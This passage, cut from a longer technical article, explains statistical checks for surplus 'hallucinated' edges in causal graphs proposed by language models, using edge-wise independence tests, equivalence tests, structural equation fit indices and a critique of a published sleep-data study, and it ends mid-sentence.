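The permutation test is available in DoWhy, an open-source Python package for causal analysis. An example in its documentation, PyWhy's *Falsification of User-Given Directed Acyclic Graphs*, removes one true edge from a simulated five-variable graph and adds one false edge. Two of the altered graph's 11 implied independences fail. Barring false alarms, both failures must come from the removed edge, since adding an edge implies no new independence, so the example unintentionally shows that a false edge can go undetected.

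The notebook tests the altered graph twice on the same data, with 20 random shufflings each time. In one run, three of the 20 shuffled graphs do as well as the altered graph, so p_LMC is 0.15 and the program rejects the altered graph. In the other, none do, so p_LMC is 0.00 and the program does not reject it. The notebook contains no comment on this contradiction.

Such a result is unsurprising with so few shufflings. If the exact p-value were 0.07, a run of 20 would give 0.00 about 23 per cent of the time and 0.15 or more about 16 per cent of the time. Five variables have only 120 possible orderings, so trying them all at the notebook's speed would take about two minutes and give the exact p-value. For larger graphs, Eulig and colleagues used 1,000 shufflings on their real data, which reduces the standard error of a p-value near 0.05 to about 0.007, from about 0.05 with 20.

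None of the true graph's 11 independences fail, but two of the 20 shuffled graphs also have no failures, so p_LMC is 0.10. Under the published rule, that value falsifies the true graph, yet the program prints that the graph is not rejected. The verdict is therefore best read alongside the number of failures and the choice of data. The test does not reject the accepted protein graph either in PyWhy's notebook or in the table above, but 21 of 49 independences (43 per cent) fail in the notebook, compared with 8 per cent in the table. The notebook appears to load the full set of cells instead of the 853 observational ones, which may explain the difference.

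In the run where the altered graph passed, PyWhy had also turned on an option that tests edges one at a time, and that option correctly suggested removing the false edge.

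## Testing each proposed edge

A graph implies independences only between variables that have no edge between them, so an analyst looking for surplus edges has to test the connected pairs as well. To test an edge X → Y, the analyst checks whether X and Y are independent given Y's other parents. If the data show no sign of dependence between them, the edge is a hallucinated dependency.

This is causal minimality applied to one edge at a time. *Shaking the causal tree* (2022) describes minimality as the condition that all of a variable's parents are "active". The test holds the other parents fixed because the proposed towns graph describes fuel use given all of its parents, as P(F | A, M, I). If fuel use is independent of altitude given temperature and road ice, this equals P(F | M, I), the corresponding piece of the graph without A → F. The other three pieces are the same in both graphs, so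 the smaller graph describes the data equally well.

For undirected graphs, statisticians call this an edge exclusion test. *A review of Gaussian Markov models for conditional independence* (2016) classes it as backward selection, or starting from a large graph and testing whether a smaller one is adequate. This approach suits graphs proposed by language models, which tend to have too many edges.

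In this test, a dependence counts in favour of the edge, whereas in the check of the whole graph it counted against the graph. A weak test, which often misses dependences, therefore helps a graph pass the whole-graph check but makes true edges look like hallucinations when each edge is tested.

The DoWhy package runs the edge test when the user turns on its "suggestions" option. In PyWhy's example, this test found the false edge, X4 → X1. DoWhy does not recommend restoring the missing true edge, X2 → X0, because a minimality test covers only edges already in the graph. A second function then deletes all the recommended edges at once, except those the user has listed to keep. The test's output lists the edge but gives no estimate or interval, so the user cannot tell whether the influence is close to zero or there are too few data to show it.

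### Altitude and fuel use, step by step

The obvious way to check A → F is to correlate altitude with fuel use. The usual test converts the correlation r to a z-score with Fisher's formula, where n is the number of towns and k is the number of variables held fixed:

z = √(n − k − 3) × ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

For a plain correlation of 0.33 among 400 towns, k is 0 and z is 19.92 × 0.343 = 6.8. Chance alone would produce a value so far from zero about once in a hundred billion samples. Someone who stopped here would take the result as confirmation of the false edge. Data from more towns would not help, because the correlation is real and comes from temperature. With 4,000 towns, z would rise to about 22.

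In the proposed graph, the other parents of fuel use are temperature and road ice. Holding temperature fixed reduces the correlation between altitude and fuel use to 0.043, as in the check of the whole graph, and the correlations of road ice with both of them to zero. Holding road ice fixed as well therefore changes nothing:

(0.043 − 0 × 0) / √((1 − 0²) × (1 − 0²)) = 0.043

k is now 2, so z is 19.87 × 0.043 = 0.86, with a p-value of 0.39. The same calculation for I → F, given temperature and altitude, gives a partial correlation of zero, so the data support neither surplus edge.

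### What a non-significant result leaves open

Altitude may still have a modest direct influence on fuel use despite the p-value of 0.39, because the 95 per cent interval for the partial correlation runs from −0.06 to 0.14. If the true partial correlation were 0.10, a test at the 5 per cent level would fail to detect it in about half of all samples of 400 towns.

Researchers often mistake a non-significant result for evidence of no effect. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, counted 108 articles in one psychology journal that contained the words "no effect", and almost all of them based that conclusion on a non-significant result. A sample can show that an effect is smaller than some size that matters, but not that it is exactly zero. To show that an effect is this small, Lakens recommends two one-sided tests. The analyst first chooses a bound, here a partial correlation of ±0.10, then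 tests whether the data rule out values at or above the upper bound and values at or below the lower one. The analyst has shown that the influence is negligible only if both tests reject those values at the 5 per cent level.

For A → F, on Fisher's scale:

- against the lower bound, (0.043 + 0.100) × 19.87 = 2.9, with a one-sided p-value of 0.002
- against the upper bound, (0.043 − 0.100) × 19.87 = −1.1, with a one-sided p-value of 0.13

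The data rule out a direct influence of −0.10 but not one of +0.10, so 400 towns are too few to show that this edge is negligible. To have an 80 per cent chance of showing it when the true value is zero, the analyst would need

n = ((1.645 + 1.282) / 0.1003)² + 5 ≈ 856

or roughly 850 towns. The 1.645 comes from the 5 per cent level, the 1.282 from the power, and the 5 from the two variables held fixed. Lakens's own route, which first converts the correlation to a difference between two groups, gives 848. With 400 towns the chance is only 27 per cent. A narrower bound quickly becomes expensive, since ±0.03 would take about 9,500 towns.

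### Supported, negligible or undecided

An edge can therefore get one of three verdicts. Isager and Fitzgerald (2024), in *Three-Sided Testing to Establish Practical Significance*, choose between them using two confidence intervals. If the whole 95 per cent interval lies beyond one of the bounds, the relationship is large enough to matter. If the whole 90 per cent interval lies between the bounds, the relationship is practically zero. Any other result is inconclusive. The 90 per cent interval is enough for the second verdict because both one-sided tests have to succeed, which limits the error rate to 5 per cent.

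Applied to the proposed towns graph with bounds of ±0.10, the rule gives:

| Edge | Held fixed | Plain correlation | Partial correlation | 95% interval | 90% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A → M | nothing | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.57 to −0.42 | −0.56 to −0.44 | supported |
| M → I | nothing | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.57 to −0.42 | −0.56 to −0.44 | supported |
| M → F | A, I | −0.60 | −0.49 | −0.56 to −0.41 | −0.55 to −0.42 | supported |
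| A → F | M, I | 0.33 | 0.04 | −0.06 to 0.14 | −0.04 to 0.13 | undecided |
| I → F | M, A | 0.30 | 0.00 | −0.10 to 0.10 | −0.08 to 0.08 | negligible |

The data support neither A → F nor I → F, so both are hallucinated dependencies. The data also show that any influence is small for I → F, but they don't show this for A → F. This difference is due to chance, because both true values are zero and the estimate for A → F happened to land further from zero in this sample.

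The third verdict, "undecided", also helps avoid deleting true edges when the sample is small. With ten towns, the 95 per cent interval for A → M runs from −0.86 to 0.19, so the result is undecided and gives no reason to delete the edge.

The rule for "supported" is stricter than an ordinary significance test. An edge with a partial correlation of 0.13 among 400 towns would be significant at the 1 per cent level, but its interval, 0.03 to 0.23, crosses the 0.10 bound, so it would count as undecided. Isager and Fitzgerald argue that this is right, because such an estimate is poor evidence that the relationship exceeds the bound. Someone who only wants to know whether any direct influence exists can reasonably use zero as the threshold for support and keep ±0.10 for judging an edge negligible.

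Isager and Fitzgerald admit that choosing the bound is the hardest part, and they advise against using standard benchmarks for small and large effects. One way to choose it is to calculate how much deleting the edge would change the estimated total effect. At a partial correlation of 0.10, A → F would add about 0.09 standard deviations of fuel use for each standard deviation of altitude. An analyst who deleted the edge and multiplied effects along the remaining arrows would get 0.30 when the true total was 0.39. If an error of that size matters, a bound of ±0.10 is too wide.

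When no such argument is available, Lakens suggests using the smallest effect the study has enough power to detect. That is a poor rule for deleting edges, because it treats stronger influences as negligible when the sample is smaller. With 400 towns the bound would be about ±0.15, and A → F would count as negligible. With 40 towns it would be about ±0.46, which is wide enough to delete many true edges.

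*A cautious approach to constraint-based causal model selection* (2024) uses the equivalence test in the graph search itself, removing an edge only when the data reject an association as large as the bound. The method is meant for people who will use the graph to choose adjustment variables. They should therefore control the probability of removing a true edge and prefer dense graphs to sparse ones. This preference makes sense for that use, since an extra edge mostly reduces precision, while a missing one can hide a variable that needs adjustment. It makes less sense for someone estimating large probability tables from few cases, because every extra parent adds more probabilities to estimate.

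### Many edges at once

Testing each edge at the 5 per cent level works well with five edges but badly with thousands. At the average precision and recall that Kumar and colleagues found for Munin1, the 186-variable network, a proposed graph has roughly 7,300 edges, of which about 130 are true. Even if the two variables in every false edge are independent given the other parents, and the tests have a false-positive rate of exactly 5 per cent, about 360 false edges would pass by chance, nearly three for every true one.

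The usual remedy is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false edges among those that pass. The Benjamini–Hochberg method ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, multiplies each by the number of tests and divides it by its rank. A smaller later result then replaces any larger one before it. *DMCD* adjusts its p-values to control this rate before it compares a language model's draft with the data. In the towns example, A → F has the fourth smallest of five p-values, so its adjusted value is 0.39 × 5 / 4 = 0.49. The three true edges still pass easily.

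This correction makes it harder for an edge to pass, so it also removes more true edges. *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026), a survey, points out that in a graph search, a false alarm adds a spurious edge, while a missed dependence deletes a true one and can also spoil the evidence needed to orient other edges. The survey concludes that controlling false discoveries among the tests does not guarantee an accurate graph.

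An analyst who uses equivalence tests to delete edges needs to correct those p-values too, because a false positive deletes an edge that should stay. The equivalence test for I → F has a p-value of 0.023, but multiplying it by five for the five edges gives 0.11, so I → F is undecided as well. Even if the sample partial correlation were exactly zero, classifying the edge as negligible after correction would require about 540 towns.

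These corrections assume that each test has its stated error rate. Eulig and colleagues note that false alarms can become more common as a test holds more variables fixed. If so, false edges are more likely to survive when they point at a variable with many proposed parents, which is probably where a language model has added the most of them.

### When the other parents are wrong

The language model also proposed the other parents, so the analyst may be holding the wrong variables fixed. A → F failed the test only because the proposed graph also contained M → F. Without that edge, road ice would be the only other parent of fuel use, the partial correlation would be 0.28, and A → F would pass. This limitation is serious for large networks, where language models find only about half of the true edges.

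A false parent can do the opposite and create support for an edge. Suppose again that house size and winter temperature are unrelated, and that both influence fuel use, with correlations of 0.40 and −0.60. A language model might propose that cold towns build smaller houses (M → H) and that high fuel bills push people into smaller houses (F → H). The second edge is reversed. To test the first, the analyst holds fuel use fixed and gets

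(0 − (−0.60) × 0.40) / √((1 − 0.60²) × (1 − 0.40²)) = 0.24 / 0.73 = 0.33

With 400 towns, z is 6.8, almost the same as for the plain correlation between altitude and fuel use. The dependence arises only from conditioning on fuel use, which is really a collider, but it has the sign the story predicts. The plain correlation between the two variables being tested is zero, and it would have been the better guide here.

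Requiring an edge to pass both checks is unsafe because a true edge can fail one of them when effects cancel. If altitude had the direct effect of −0.30 that makes its plain correlation with fuel use vanish, the partial correlation given temperature would be −0.29, so the edge test would rightly support A → F. But if the proposed graph lacked M → F and had no other parents for fuel use, the edge test would reduce to the plain correlation, and the true edge would be mistaken for a hallucination. The cancellation need not be exact, since with 400 towns any direct effect between about −0.20 and −0.40 would leave a plain correlation too small to be significant.

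A zero correlation with a strong partial correlation can mean either a collider or a cancellation, so the analyst has to consider which arrows might be wrong. As a safeguard, the analyst can hold fixed every other variable that comes before Y in the causal order, whether or not the model drew it as a parent. If the order is right and no common cause is hidden, this includes the missing parents and excludes effects of Y. However, it requires more data, and if the order is wrong, the test can again condition on a collider.

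Even with the right parents, a partial correlation can miss an influence that changes sign between cold and mild winters. Regression tests compare a model of Y that includes X with one that omits it. They suit yes-or-no outcomes and mixed data but have the same weakness. *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* warns that a zero coefficient generally shows only that X does not change the average of Y. It shows full independence only if the model has the right form and leaves out no interactions.

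Even with the right variables held fixed, a false edge can still pass if it is reversed or rests on a hidden common cause.

### Near-duplicate parents and the order of removal

Suppose the records also include the number of frosty nights, which correlates at −0.98 with winter temperature. A language model would probably draw arrows from both variables to fuel use. If frosty nights correlate with fuel use at 0.60 and temperature at −0.60, and we leave the other variables aside, the partial correlation for temperature is

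(−0.60 − (−0.98) × 0.60) / √((1 − 0.98²) × (1 − 0.60²)) = −0.012 / 0.159 = −0.075

The value for frosty nights is +0.075. Each edge has a p-value of 0.13, so a program that removes every non-significant edge would delete both, although the two variables together explain 36 per cent of the variation in fuel use. DoWhy's function for applying all suggestions at once carries this risk.

With 400 towns, an equivalence test avoids the mistake because it leaves both edges undecided. With more than about 4,400 towns, it would declare each edge negligible. That would be correct in the narrow sense that each adds almost nothing once the other is known, but it would be a mistake to infer that neither matters. Testing both edges jointly prevents this mistake, as does removing one edge and then retesting the other. When frosty nights are removed, temperature again has a correlation of −0.60, with a z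 of nearly 14.

So it is safer to remove one edge at a time, starting with the one that has the strongest evidence of being negligible. After each removal, the analyst needs to retest only the remaining edges into the same variable, because the parents of the other variables have not changed. In the towns, removing I → F does not change the tests of A → M and M → I, and A → F still has a partial correlation of 0.043.

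The drawback is that the result can depend on the order. Removing one near-duplicate keeps the other in the graph, and a tiny difference in the sample may decide which one is removed. *A Review on Algorithms for Constraint-based Causal Discovery* (2016) warns that an error early in a search can cascade into many errors in the final graph. Some programs avoid dependence on order by fixing the list of parents for a whole round of tests, but if they then remove every edge that failed, they delete both duplicates. It is better to keep the variable that plausibly acts on the outcome, or to merge the two.

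Removing an edge also makes the remaining tests slightly stronger, because fewer variables have to be held fixed. *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* says that power drops sharply as the number of variables held fixed grows, but the size of the drop depends on the test. In Fisher's formula, holding one more variable fixed has the same effect as removing one town from the sample, which hardly matters with 400 towns. Holding another variable fixed matters far more in tests that split the towns into groups, because the groups shrink quickly.

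The analyst can sometimes test an edge without holding every other parent fixed. *Multiple Testing and Error Control in Gaussian Graphical Model Selection* describes a shortcut for undirected graphs, which applies when a larger graph is known to contain all the true edges. The analyst removes the edge from that larger graph, finds the smallest set of variables that separates its two ends, and tests the edge given only that set. In the proposed towns graph without A → F, every route from altitude to fuel use that could carry a dependence passes through temperature, so the test only needs to condition on temperature. The reduction in conditioning variables is small here, but it grows with the number of surplus parents.

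### Coarse categories

Recording each winter only as cold or mild made the true graph fail its tests, and it would also lead an ordinary edge test to support two false edges, A → F and I → F. The partial correlation for A → F, given the cold-or-mild label and road ice, is 0.16 (p = 0.001), and for I → F it is 0.12 (p = 0.02). The three-way rule would leave both edges undecided, but with more than about 1,000 towns it would count A → F as supported.

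Dividing the other variables into categories has the opposite effect, weakening true edges. If we split both altitude and temperature at their medians, their correlation changes from −0.50 to −0.33. *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* notes that binning can make tests more stable in very small samples, but that it also reduces weak and nonlinear dependences. It is generally better to use the original measurements when they are available.

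When only the categories are available, we may still be able to estimate the correlations between the underlying variables. *A Sample-Efficient Conditional Independence Test in the Presence of Discretization* (Sun, Yao and colleagues, 2025) assumes that each category is a range of an unseen variable and that the unseen variables are jointly normal. We can then estimate how strongly two variables correlate from the share of cases in each cell of a table. For example, if we split temperature and fuel use at their medians, 25 per cent of towns would be both cold and heavy users of fuel if the two variables were unrelated. A share of 35 per cent implies an underlying correlation of about −0.60. We can use these estimates to calculate partial correlations as before, and the spurious evidence for A → F disappears.

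An earlier version of the method first reduced every variable to two categories, which wasted information. Sun and colleagues use all the cells together and prove that this gives more precise estimates. The estimates are still less precise than ones from the original measurements, so the analyst needs more towns to reach a conclusion. They also depend on normality, which would be doubtful for a variable such as icy days if many towns have none.

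## Checking the graph with structural equation models

A structural equation model combines the edge tests for a whole graph and adds a check of the pairs that have no edge. It has one equation for each variable and one coefficient for each arrow. For the proposed towns graph, with every variable in units of standard deviations, the equations are:

M = a·A + error

I = b·M + error

F = c·M + d·A + e·I + error

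Altitude has no parents, so it has no coefficients to estimate. Chen and Pearl (2015), in *Graphical Tools for Linear Structural Equation Modeling*, show that ordinary regression can estimate such a model one equation at a time, provided the graph has no cycles and the error terms are unrelated, which rules out hidden common causes. The coefficients are causal effects only if the graph is right. The 400 towns give these estimates:

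| Edge | Coefficient | Standard error | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A → M | −0.50 | 0.043 | < 0.001 |
| M → I | −0.50 | 0.043 | < 0.001 |
| M → F | −0.58 | 0.052 | < 0.001 |
| A → F | 0.04 | 0.046 | 0.39 |
| I → F | 0.00 | 0.046 | 1.00 |

The p-values match those of the separate edge tests, because a regression coefficient is zero exactly when the partial correlation given the same variables is zero. A → F therefore remains undecided.

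### Overall fit and the edges that are missing

The equations also imply a correlation for every pair of variables. Chen and Pearl describe the rule for calculating it, which the geneticist Sewall Wright published in 1921. The rule is to multiply the coefficients along each path between the two variables that contains no collider, then add the products. For altitude and fuel use, the true towns graph implies 0.30, as we saw, while the proposed graph implies (−0.50) × (−0.58) + 0.04 = 0.33. The proposed graph matches the observed correlation exactly, but only because its surplus edge fits the sampling error.

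Software summarises all such gaps in a chi-square statistic. If the graph is right, the statistic should be close to its degrees of freedom, which in models like these equal the number of pairs without an edge. Researchers usually report some fit indices as well. *Score-based Greedy Search for Structure Identification of Partially Observed Linear Causal Models* (2025) gives the formulas for two common ones, the root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) and the comparative fit index (CFI):

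RMSEA = √(max(χ² − df, 0) / (df × (n − 1)))

CFI = 1 − max(χ² − df, 0) / max(χ₀² − df₀, 0)

Here χ₀² and df₀ are the chi-square and degrees of freedom of a baseline graph with no edges. For the towns, these are 408 and 6. An RMSEA of 0 and a CFI of 1 are the best possible scores.

| Graph | df | χ² | p-value | RMSEA | CFI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True graph | 3 | 0.7 | 0.86 | 0 | 1 |
| Proposed graph | 1 | 0.0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1 |
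| Every pair joined | 0 | 0.0 | none | none | 1 |
| True graph without M → I | 4 | 115.5 | < 0.001 | 0.26 | 0.72 |
| True graph with F → M in place of M → F | 3 | 46.0 | < 0.001 | 0.19 | 0.89 |
| The same, plus A → F | 2 | 0.0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1 |

A graph that joins every pair of variables fits any data perfectly because it has a coefficient for every correlation. Adding an arrow never raises the chi-square, so a good overall fit is no evidence that the graph is free of surplus edges. It supports only the absence of the edges that the graph leaves out.

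RMSEA is sometimes recommended because it penalises complexity. It does this by dividing the misfit by the degrees of freedom, so the penalty applies only when there is some misfit. Adding the false edge A → F to the graph without M → I raises its RMSEA from 0.26 to 0.31 and leaves its CFI at 0.72. Adding the same edge to the true graph changes neither index. *Reference-State Bootstrap Correction and Kernel Characterization of Residual-Based Fit Indices* (2026) notes that CFI reflects parsimony only weakly, and suggests comparing models directly as another option.

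Such a comparison does work for surplus edges. The true graph is the proposed graph without A → F and I → F. Deleting these edges raises the chi-square by only 0.75 for two degrees of freedom (p = 0.69), so the data give no reason to keep either one. This kind of joint test is also necessary for near-duplicate parents.

Modification indices help analysts find missing edges by estimating how far the chi-square would fall if a particular parameter were added. Researchers use them, along with the expected size of the new coefficient, to choose what to add (Garnier-Villarreal and Jorgensen, 2025, *Evaluating local model misspecification with modification indices in Bayesian Structural Equation Modeling*). In the graph without M → I, the index for that arrow is about 100, which correctly identifies the missing edge. In the graph with F → M, however, the index for A → F is about 44. Adding that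 arrow gives a perfect fit, but the graph then has two wrong arrows.

*Rethinking Structural Equation Modeling in Political Science* (Zheng, 2025) recommends Lagrange multiplier tests (modification indices) for finding omitted paths and Wald tests for removing unnecessary ones. Zheng considers omitted paths the main cause of a wrong model. Graphs from language models more often contain unnecessary paths, so it is better to start with the Wald test, which here amounts to testing the coefficients. Zheng also says that a very large chi-square often results from too many free parameters. That may happen when a model has unmeasured variables and the data cannot determine its parameters, but it cannot happen here.

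### The dispute over cut-offs

By convention, a model fits well if its CFI is at least 0.95 and its RMSEA is at most 0.06. Zheng describes a long disagreement about such rules. Some methodologists would rely on the chi-square alone, because fit indices let researchers call a wrong model adequate, especially if they report only the indices that favor their model.

Critics usually object that in a large sample the chi-square test rejects models over trivial errors. Suppose there were 40,000 towns with the same correlations. The true graph's chi-square would be 75 with 3 degrees of freedom, which would decisively reject the graph, but its RMSEA would be only 0.02. Both results would be reasonable, because with that many towns the extra 0.03 in the correlation would no longer be sampling error. Altitude would have a direct but very weak influence on fuel use.

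*Why we need to abandon fixed cutoffs for goodness-of-fit indices* (Groskurth, Bluemke and Lechner, 2023) argues that a cut-off is valid only in settings like the simulations that produced it. In the towns example, an RMSEA limit of 0.06 would reject the true graph in about 6 per cent of samples with 400 towns and about 25 per cent of samples with 100.

Analysts can instead simulate data from their own model to see which fit-index values a correct model produces. *Calibrating fit-index cutoffs for sparse ordinal CFA* (2026) does this for survey answers in ordered categories, setting each limit so that it rejects a correct model 5 per cent of the time. These limits often differed from the conventional ones. *The simulation-cum-ROC approach* (2025) also derives tailored limits from simulations, weighing false alarms against missed errors. Tailored limits are better than fixed ones, but no limit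 will detect a surplus edge.

*Characterizing Unsystematic Dispersion Of Misfit In Structural Equation Models* warns that good overall fit can hide a serious error in one part of a large graph. The reversed arrow F → M gives the small towns graph an RMSEA of 0.19. The same error would give an RMSEA of about 0.03 in a graph with 100 degrees of freedom that otherwise fitted as well as a correct graph should. The chi-square test would still reject that graph (p = 0.003), but would not show where the error was. *Local Fit Evaluation of Structural Equation Models Using Graphical Criteria* (2018) contrasts such overall indices with checks read off the graph, like the independence tests described earlier, which show which pair of variables is at fault.

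### A study of sleep and lifestyle

In *Can LLMs Assist Expert Elicitation for Probabilistic Causal Modeling?*, Shaposhnyk, Zahorska and Yanushkevich (2025) used structural equations to check a graph that language models had helped to build. They used a public dataset of about 400 records on sleep, stress, exercise, occupation and health. After removing duplicates and outliers, they grouped the values of continuous variables into categories, such as low, moderate and high stress.

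Shaposhnyk and colleagues used two models, GPT-4o and Claude. One proposed causal relations, and the other reviewed them for implausible claims and hidden common causes. The reviewer confirmed 10 of the 12 proposed relations. It also named possible common causes that the dataset lacks, including depression, income and flexible working hours. For two pairs, sleep duration and stress, and heart rate and stress, the influence seemed to run both ways. Since a Bayesian network can't contain cycles, the researchers chose the more plausible direction themselves.

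The final graph has 10 variables and 12 edges, and 11 of the edge coefficients were significant. The edge from physical activity to sleep quality was not significant, with a coefficient of 0.014 and a p-value of 0.60. It is a hallucinated dependency in the sense used here, even though the outputs of both language models supported it.

Shaposhnyk and colleagues' figures give a fairly precise estimate of a small effect, at least if the effect is linear. This counts against their suggestion that the dataset may be too small to show the relation. The p-value implies a standard error of about 0.026, and so a 95 per cent interval from roughly −0.04 to 0.07. If the software numbered the categories 1, 2, 3, moving up one category of activity changes sleep quality by at most 0.07 of a category.

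The 11 significant edges are weaker support for the graph than they seem. Four of them point at a variable with no other parent: daily steps → physical activity, gender → occupation, sleep disorder → heart rate, and physical activity → body-mass category. With only one parent in the equation, the test only checks for correlation, and A → F would pass it easily. A correlation between daily steps and physical activity is also unsurprising because walking is a form of physical activity.

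The language models may not have worked from general knowledge alone. The template for the first prompt includes relations that a causal discovery program had already found in the dataset, with an instruction to interpret them. If Shaposhnyk and colleagues filled it in as written, they tested some edges on the same records those edges came from. They also report no chi-square or other test of the 33 pairs that the graph leaves unconnected.

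### Significance and direction

Shaposhnyk and colleagues applied the same check to a graph they learned from the data with the BIC score. The table's caption attributes this graph to the language model, but the text makes clear that it is the BIC graph. Twelve of its 13 edges were significant, about the same share as in the language models' graph. But these include occupation → age and occupation → gender, which Shaposhnyk and colleagues rightly call illogical.

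Three pairs of variables have opposite arrows in the two graphs:

| Pair | Language models' graph | BIC graph |
|---|---|---|
| Gender and occupation | gender → occupation, p = 0.0001 | occupation → gender, p = 0.0001 |
| Heart rate and stress | heart rate → stress, p < 0.001 | stress → heart rate, p < 0.001 |
| Occupation and stress | occupation → stress, p = 0.0008 | stress → occupation, p = 0.07 |

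The first two pairs pass in both directions because regressing X on Y gives the same p-value as regressing Y on X when no other variables are involved. In the towns, M → A has a coefficient of −0.50 and the same tiny p-value as A → M.

Only one direction between occupation and stress is significant, but this is not evidence for that direction, because the two regressions held different variables fixed. The regression for stress included sleep duration and heart rate as well as occupation, while the regression for occupation included only stress. Such differences can change whether an arrow is significant. For example, the arrow from stress to heart rate was significant in the BIC graph but not in a third graph, which people had drawn. Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *From Structural Equation Modelling to Double Machine Learning* that a significant path is a result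 within one particular model.

Larger coefficients do not reveal the direction either. *Revisiting Equivalent Structural Models Through the Mediation Models' Markov Equivalence Class* (Cintron and Thoemmes, 2026) reports that journal reviewers still ask authors to reverse some arrows and see which version "wins". The paper uses an invented example to show why this fails. In the true model, X affects Y both directly (0.70) and through M, with coefficients of 0.10 for X → M and 0.40 for M → Y, so the indirect effect is 0.04. If an analyst reverses the arrow between M and Y, the indirect effect of X on M through Y is 0.65. The wrong model therefore has the larger indirect effect, although both models fit the data identically.

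If an arrow joins each pair of three variables, there are six possible graphs without cycles, and all six fit the data equally well. Cintron and Thoemmes count 25 graphs if a hidden common cause may replace any of the arrows. Choosing among them requires time order, experiments or further assumptions, which are covered under the checks of direction.

### Why lower entropy is not evidence for a graph

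Shaposhnyk and colleagues also compared the networks by entropy, a measure of uncertainty. For each variable they calculated

H = −Σ P(x) log P(x)

where P(x) is the probability that the network gives to each value before anyone enters any evidence. The average was 1.42 for the language models' network and 1.48 for both the BIC network and the one that people had drawn. They take the lower figure as a sign of a clearer structure and less uncertain predictions.

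But these probabilities depend mostly on how common each value is in the data and hardly at all on the arrows. If we split every variable in the towns data at its median, half the towns fall in each group, so each variable has an entropy of 1 bit. The average is then 1 bit for the true graph, the proposed graph and a graph with no edges.

The averages in the study also cover different variables, because the BIC network includes age and the language models' network does not. If age had an entropy of about 2.0 and the other ten variables had the same entropies in both networks, leaving out age would account for the whole difference between the averages. The other entropies were not quite identical, since the minimum and maximum differ slightly between the networks, but such small differences could come from how each network combines its probability tables. The human graph had the lowest median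 entropy of the three.

Measuring how uncertain each variable is once its parents are known would at least depend on the arrows. In the towns, knowing whether the winter was cold reduces the entropy of fuel use from 1 bit to about 0.88. But adding a parent can never raise this entropy in the data used to estimate the tables, so the measure would favour surplus edges. Low entropy also doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a network that was completely certain of a wrong answer every time would have an entropy of zero.

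### The records are synthetic

Kaggle's description of the *Sleep Health And Lifestyle Dataset* includes its creator's note that the data are "synthetic and created by me for illustrative purposes". The description lists 400 rows, but a London School of Economics course page, *A model solution for the W08 summative*, loads the file and shows 374.

The 11 significant coefficients therefore reflect how someone generated the records, not how sleep affects stress in people. The creator may have built in common beliefs about sleep, which language models also learn from text. Agreement between the graph and the data would then show only that they share assumptions. Likewise, the missing effect of physical activity on sleep quality is no evidence that exercise does not help real people sleep.

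This matters because Shaposhnyk and colleagues use the network to calculate, for example, that a nurse with normal sleep duration, little physical activity and poor sleep quality has a 42 per cent chance of high stress, compared with 4 per cent for one with good sleep quality. These figures are suitable for demonstrating the software but not for advising nurses. Synthetic data can be an excellent test of a causal graph, but only if their creator publishes the process that generated them, so that others can compare the graph with that process.

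### Categories and curves

The sleep study also shows what can go wrong with categorical variables. Occupation has 11 categories with no natural order, yet every edge to or from it has a single coefficient, so the software must have treated the occupations as numbers. The coefficient of −1.34 for gender → occupation then compares men's average occupation number with women's. Numbering the occupations differently would change both the coefficient and its p-value.

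The standard way to include an unordered variable as a parent is to give each category but one its own yes-or-no variable and test their coefficients together. Occupation, for example, needs ten coefficients. When the unordered variable is the outcome, the analyst must model the probability of each category instead of using a linear equation. For ordered categories such as low, moderate and high stress, Zheng recommends a weighted least squares method instead of the usual maximum likelihood. This method, like that of Sun and colleagues, starts from estimated correlations between the underlying variables.

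Coarse categories can also make a false graph look better than the true one. With the cold-or-mild winter records, the usual linear model gives:

| Graph | df | χ² | RMSEA | CFI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True graph | 3 | 22.5 | 0.13 | 0.92 |
| Proposed graph | 1 | 4.7 | 0.10 | 0.99 |

An analyst who chose between the graphs by their fit would keep both false edges.

Curved relationships can make false edges look supported, as they do with partial correlations, and can hide real effects. If moderate exercise improved sleep but very hard exercise made it worse, the linear coefficient could be close to zero.

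Chan and colleagues check linear paths with double machine learning before deleting any of them. This method works much like the generalised covariance measure and uses a flexible program, such as a random forest, to make the predictions. If a result changes with the method, they treat that as a reason for caution. They also warn that the check cannot remove the influence of hidden common causes or prove the direction of an arrow.

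### Coefficients from the language model itself

An analyst without data could also ask the language model for the coefficients. *Linear-LLM-SCM* (Yamaoka, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) tested this on seven published networks of at most 15 variables each, on subjects such as household spending, food security and muscle wasting. For each variable, the prompt described its parents, their units and their possible ranges, and the model returned a linear equation. If the equation could produce impossible values, a program prompted the model again. Yamaoka and colleagues ran each of four models 25 times on each network and compared the answers with the published coefficients.

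The results were uneven. One measure compares the relative sizes of the coefficients within each equation, with 0 for a perfect match. On the food security network, GPT-5.4 scored 0.11 and the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, scored 0.45. On the muscle-wasting network, every model scored 0.98 or higher. Each of the three larger models also gave different answers when given the same prompt again, even at a temperature of zero, the setting meant to make answers repeatable. Changing the units from micromolar to nanomolar sometimes improved the answers, though it does not change the biology.

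Yamaoka and colleagues also made four versions of the household spending network, each with one false edge added. In every version, the coefficients from three of the models moved further from the published ones. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, the distance rose from 1.00 without a false edge to between 1.24 and 1.99 with one. GPT-5.4's coefficients moved closer in every version, and its distance fell from 1.96 to between 0.90 and 1.74. There is no obvious reason why a false edge should help. GPT-5.4 ran with its reasoning switched off, so it may be capable of better results than these.

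These scores don't show what coefficient the models gave the false edge. A value near zero would suggest that a model can detect a surplus edge when asked to estimate its coefficient. But the prompt presents every parent as a real cause, which discourages an answer of zero. A model that proposed A → F because mountain towns burn more fuel would probably give the edge a positive coefficient for the same reason, so the coefficient would not be independent evidence for the edge.

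## Scores and held-out prediction

Adding an edge never worsens a graph's fit to the data used for estimation, so a good fit to that data does not test whether an edge is surplus. The analyst can correct for this by penalizing each extra parameter or by measuring the fit on data held out from estimation. Both methods start from the log-likelihood.

### Log-likelihood and BIC

The log-likelihood of a graph is the logarithm of the probability it gives to the records, once the analyst has estimated its coefficients or tables. Since a Bayesian network has one piece for each variable, the log-likelihood of the true towns graph is

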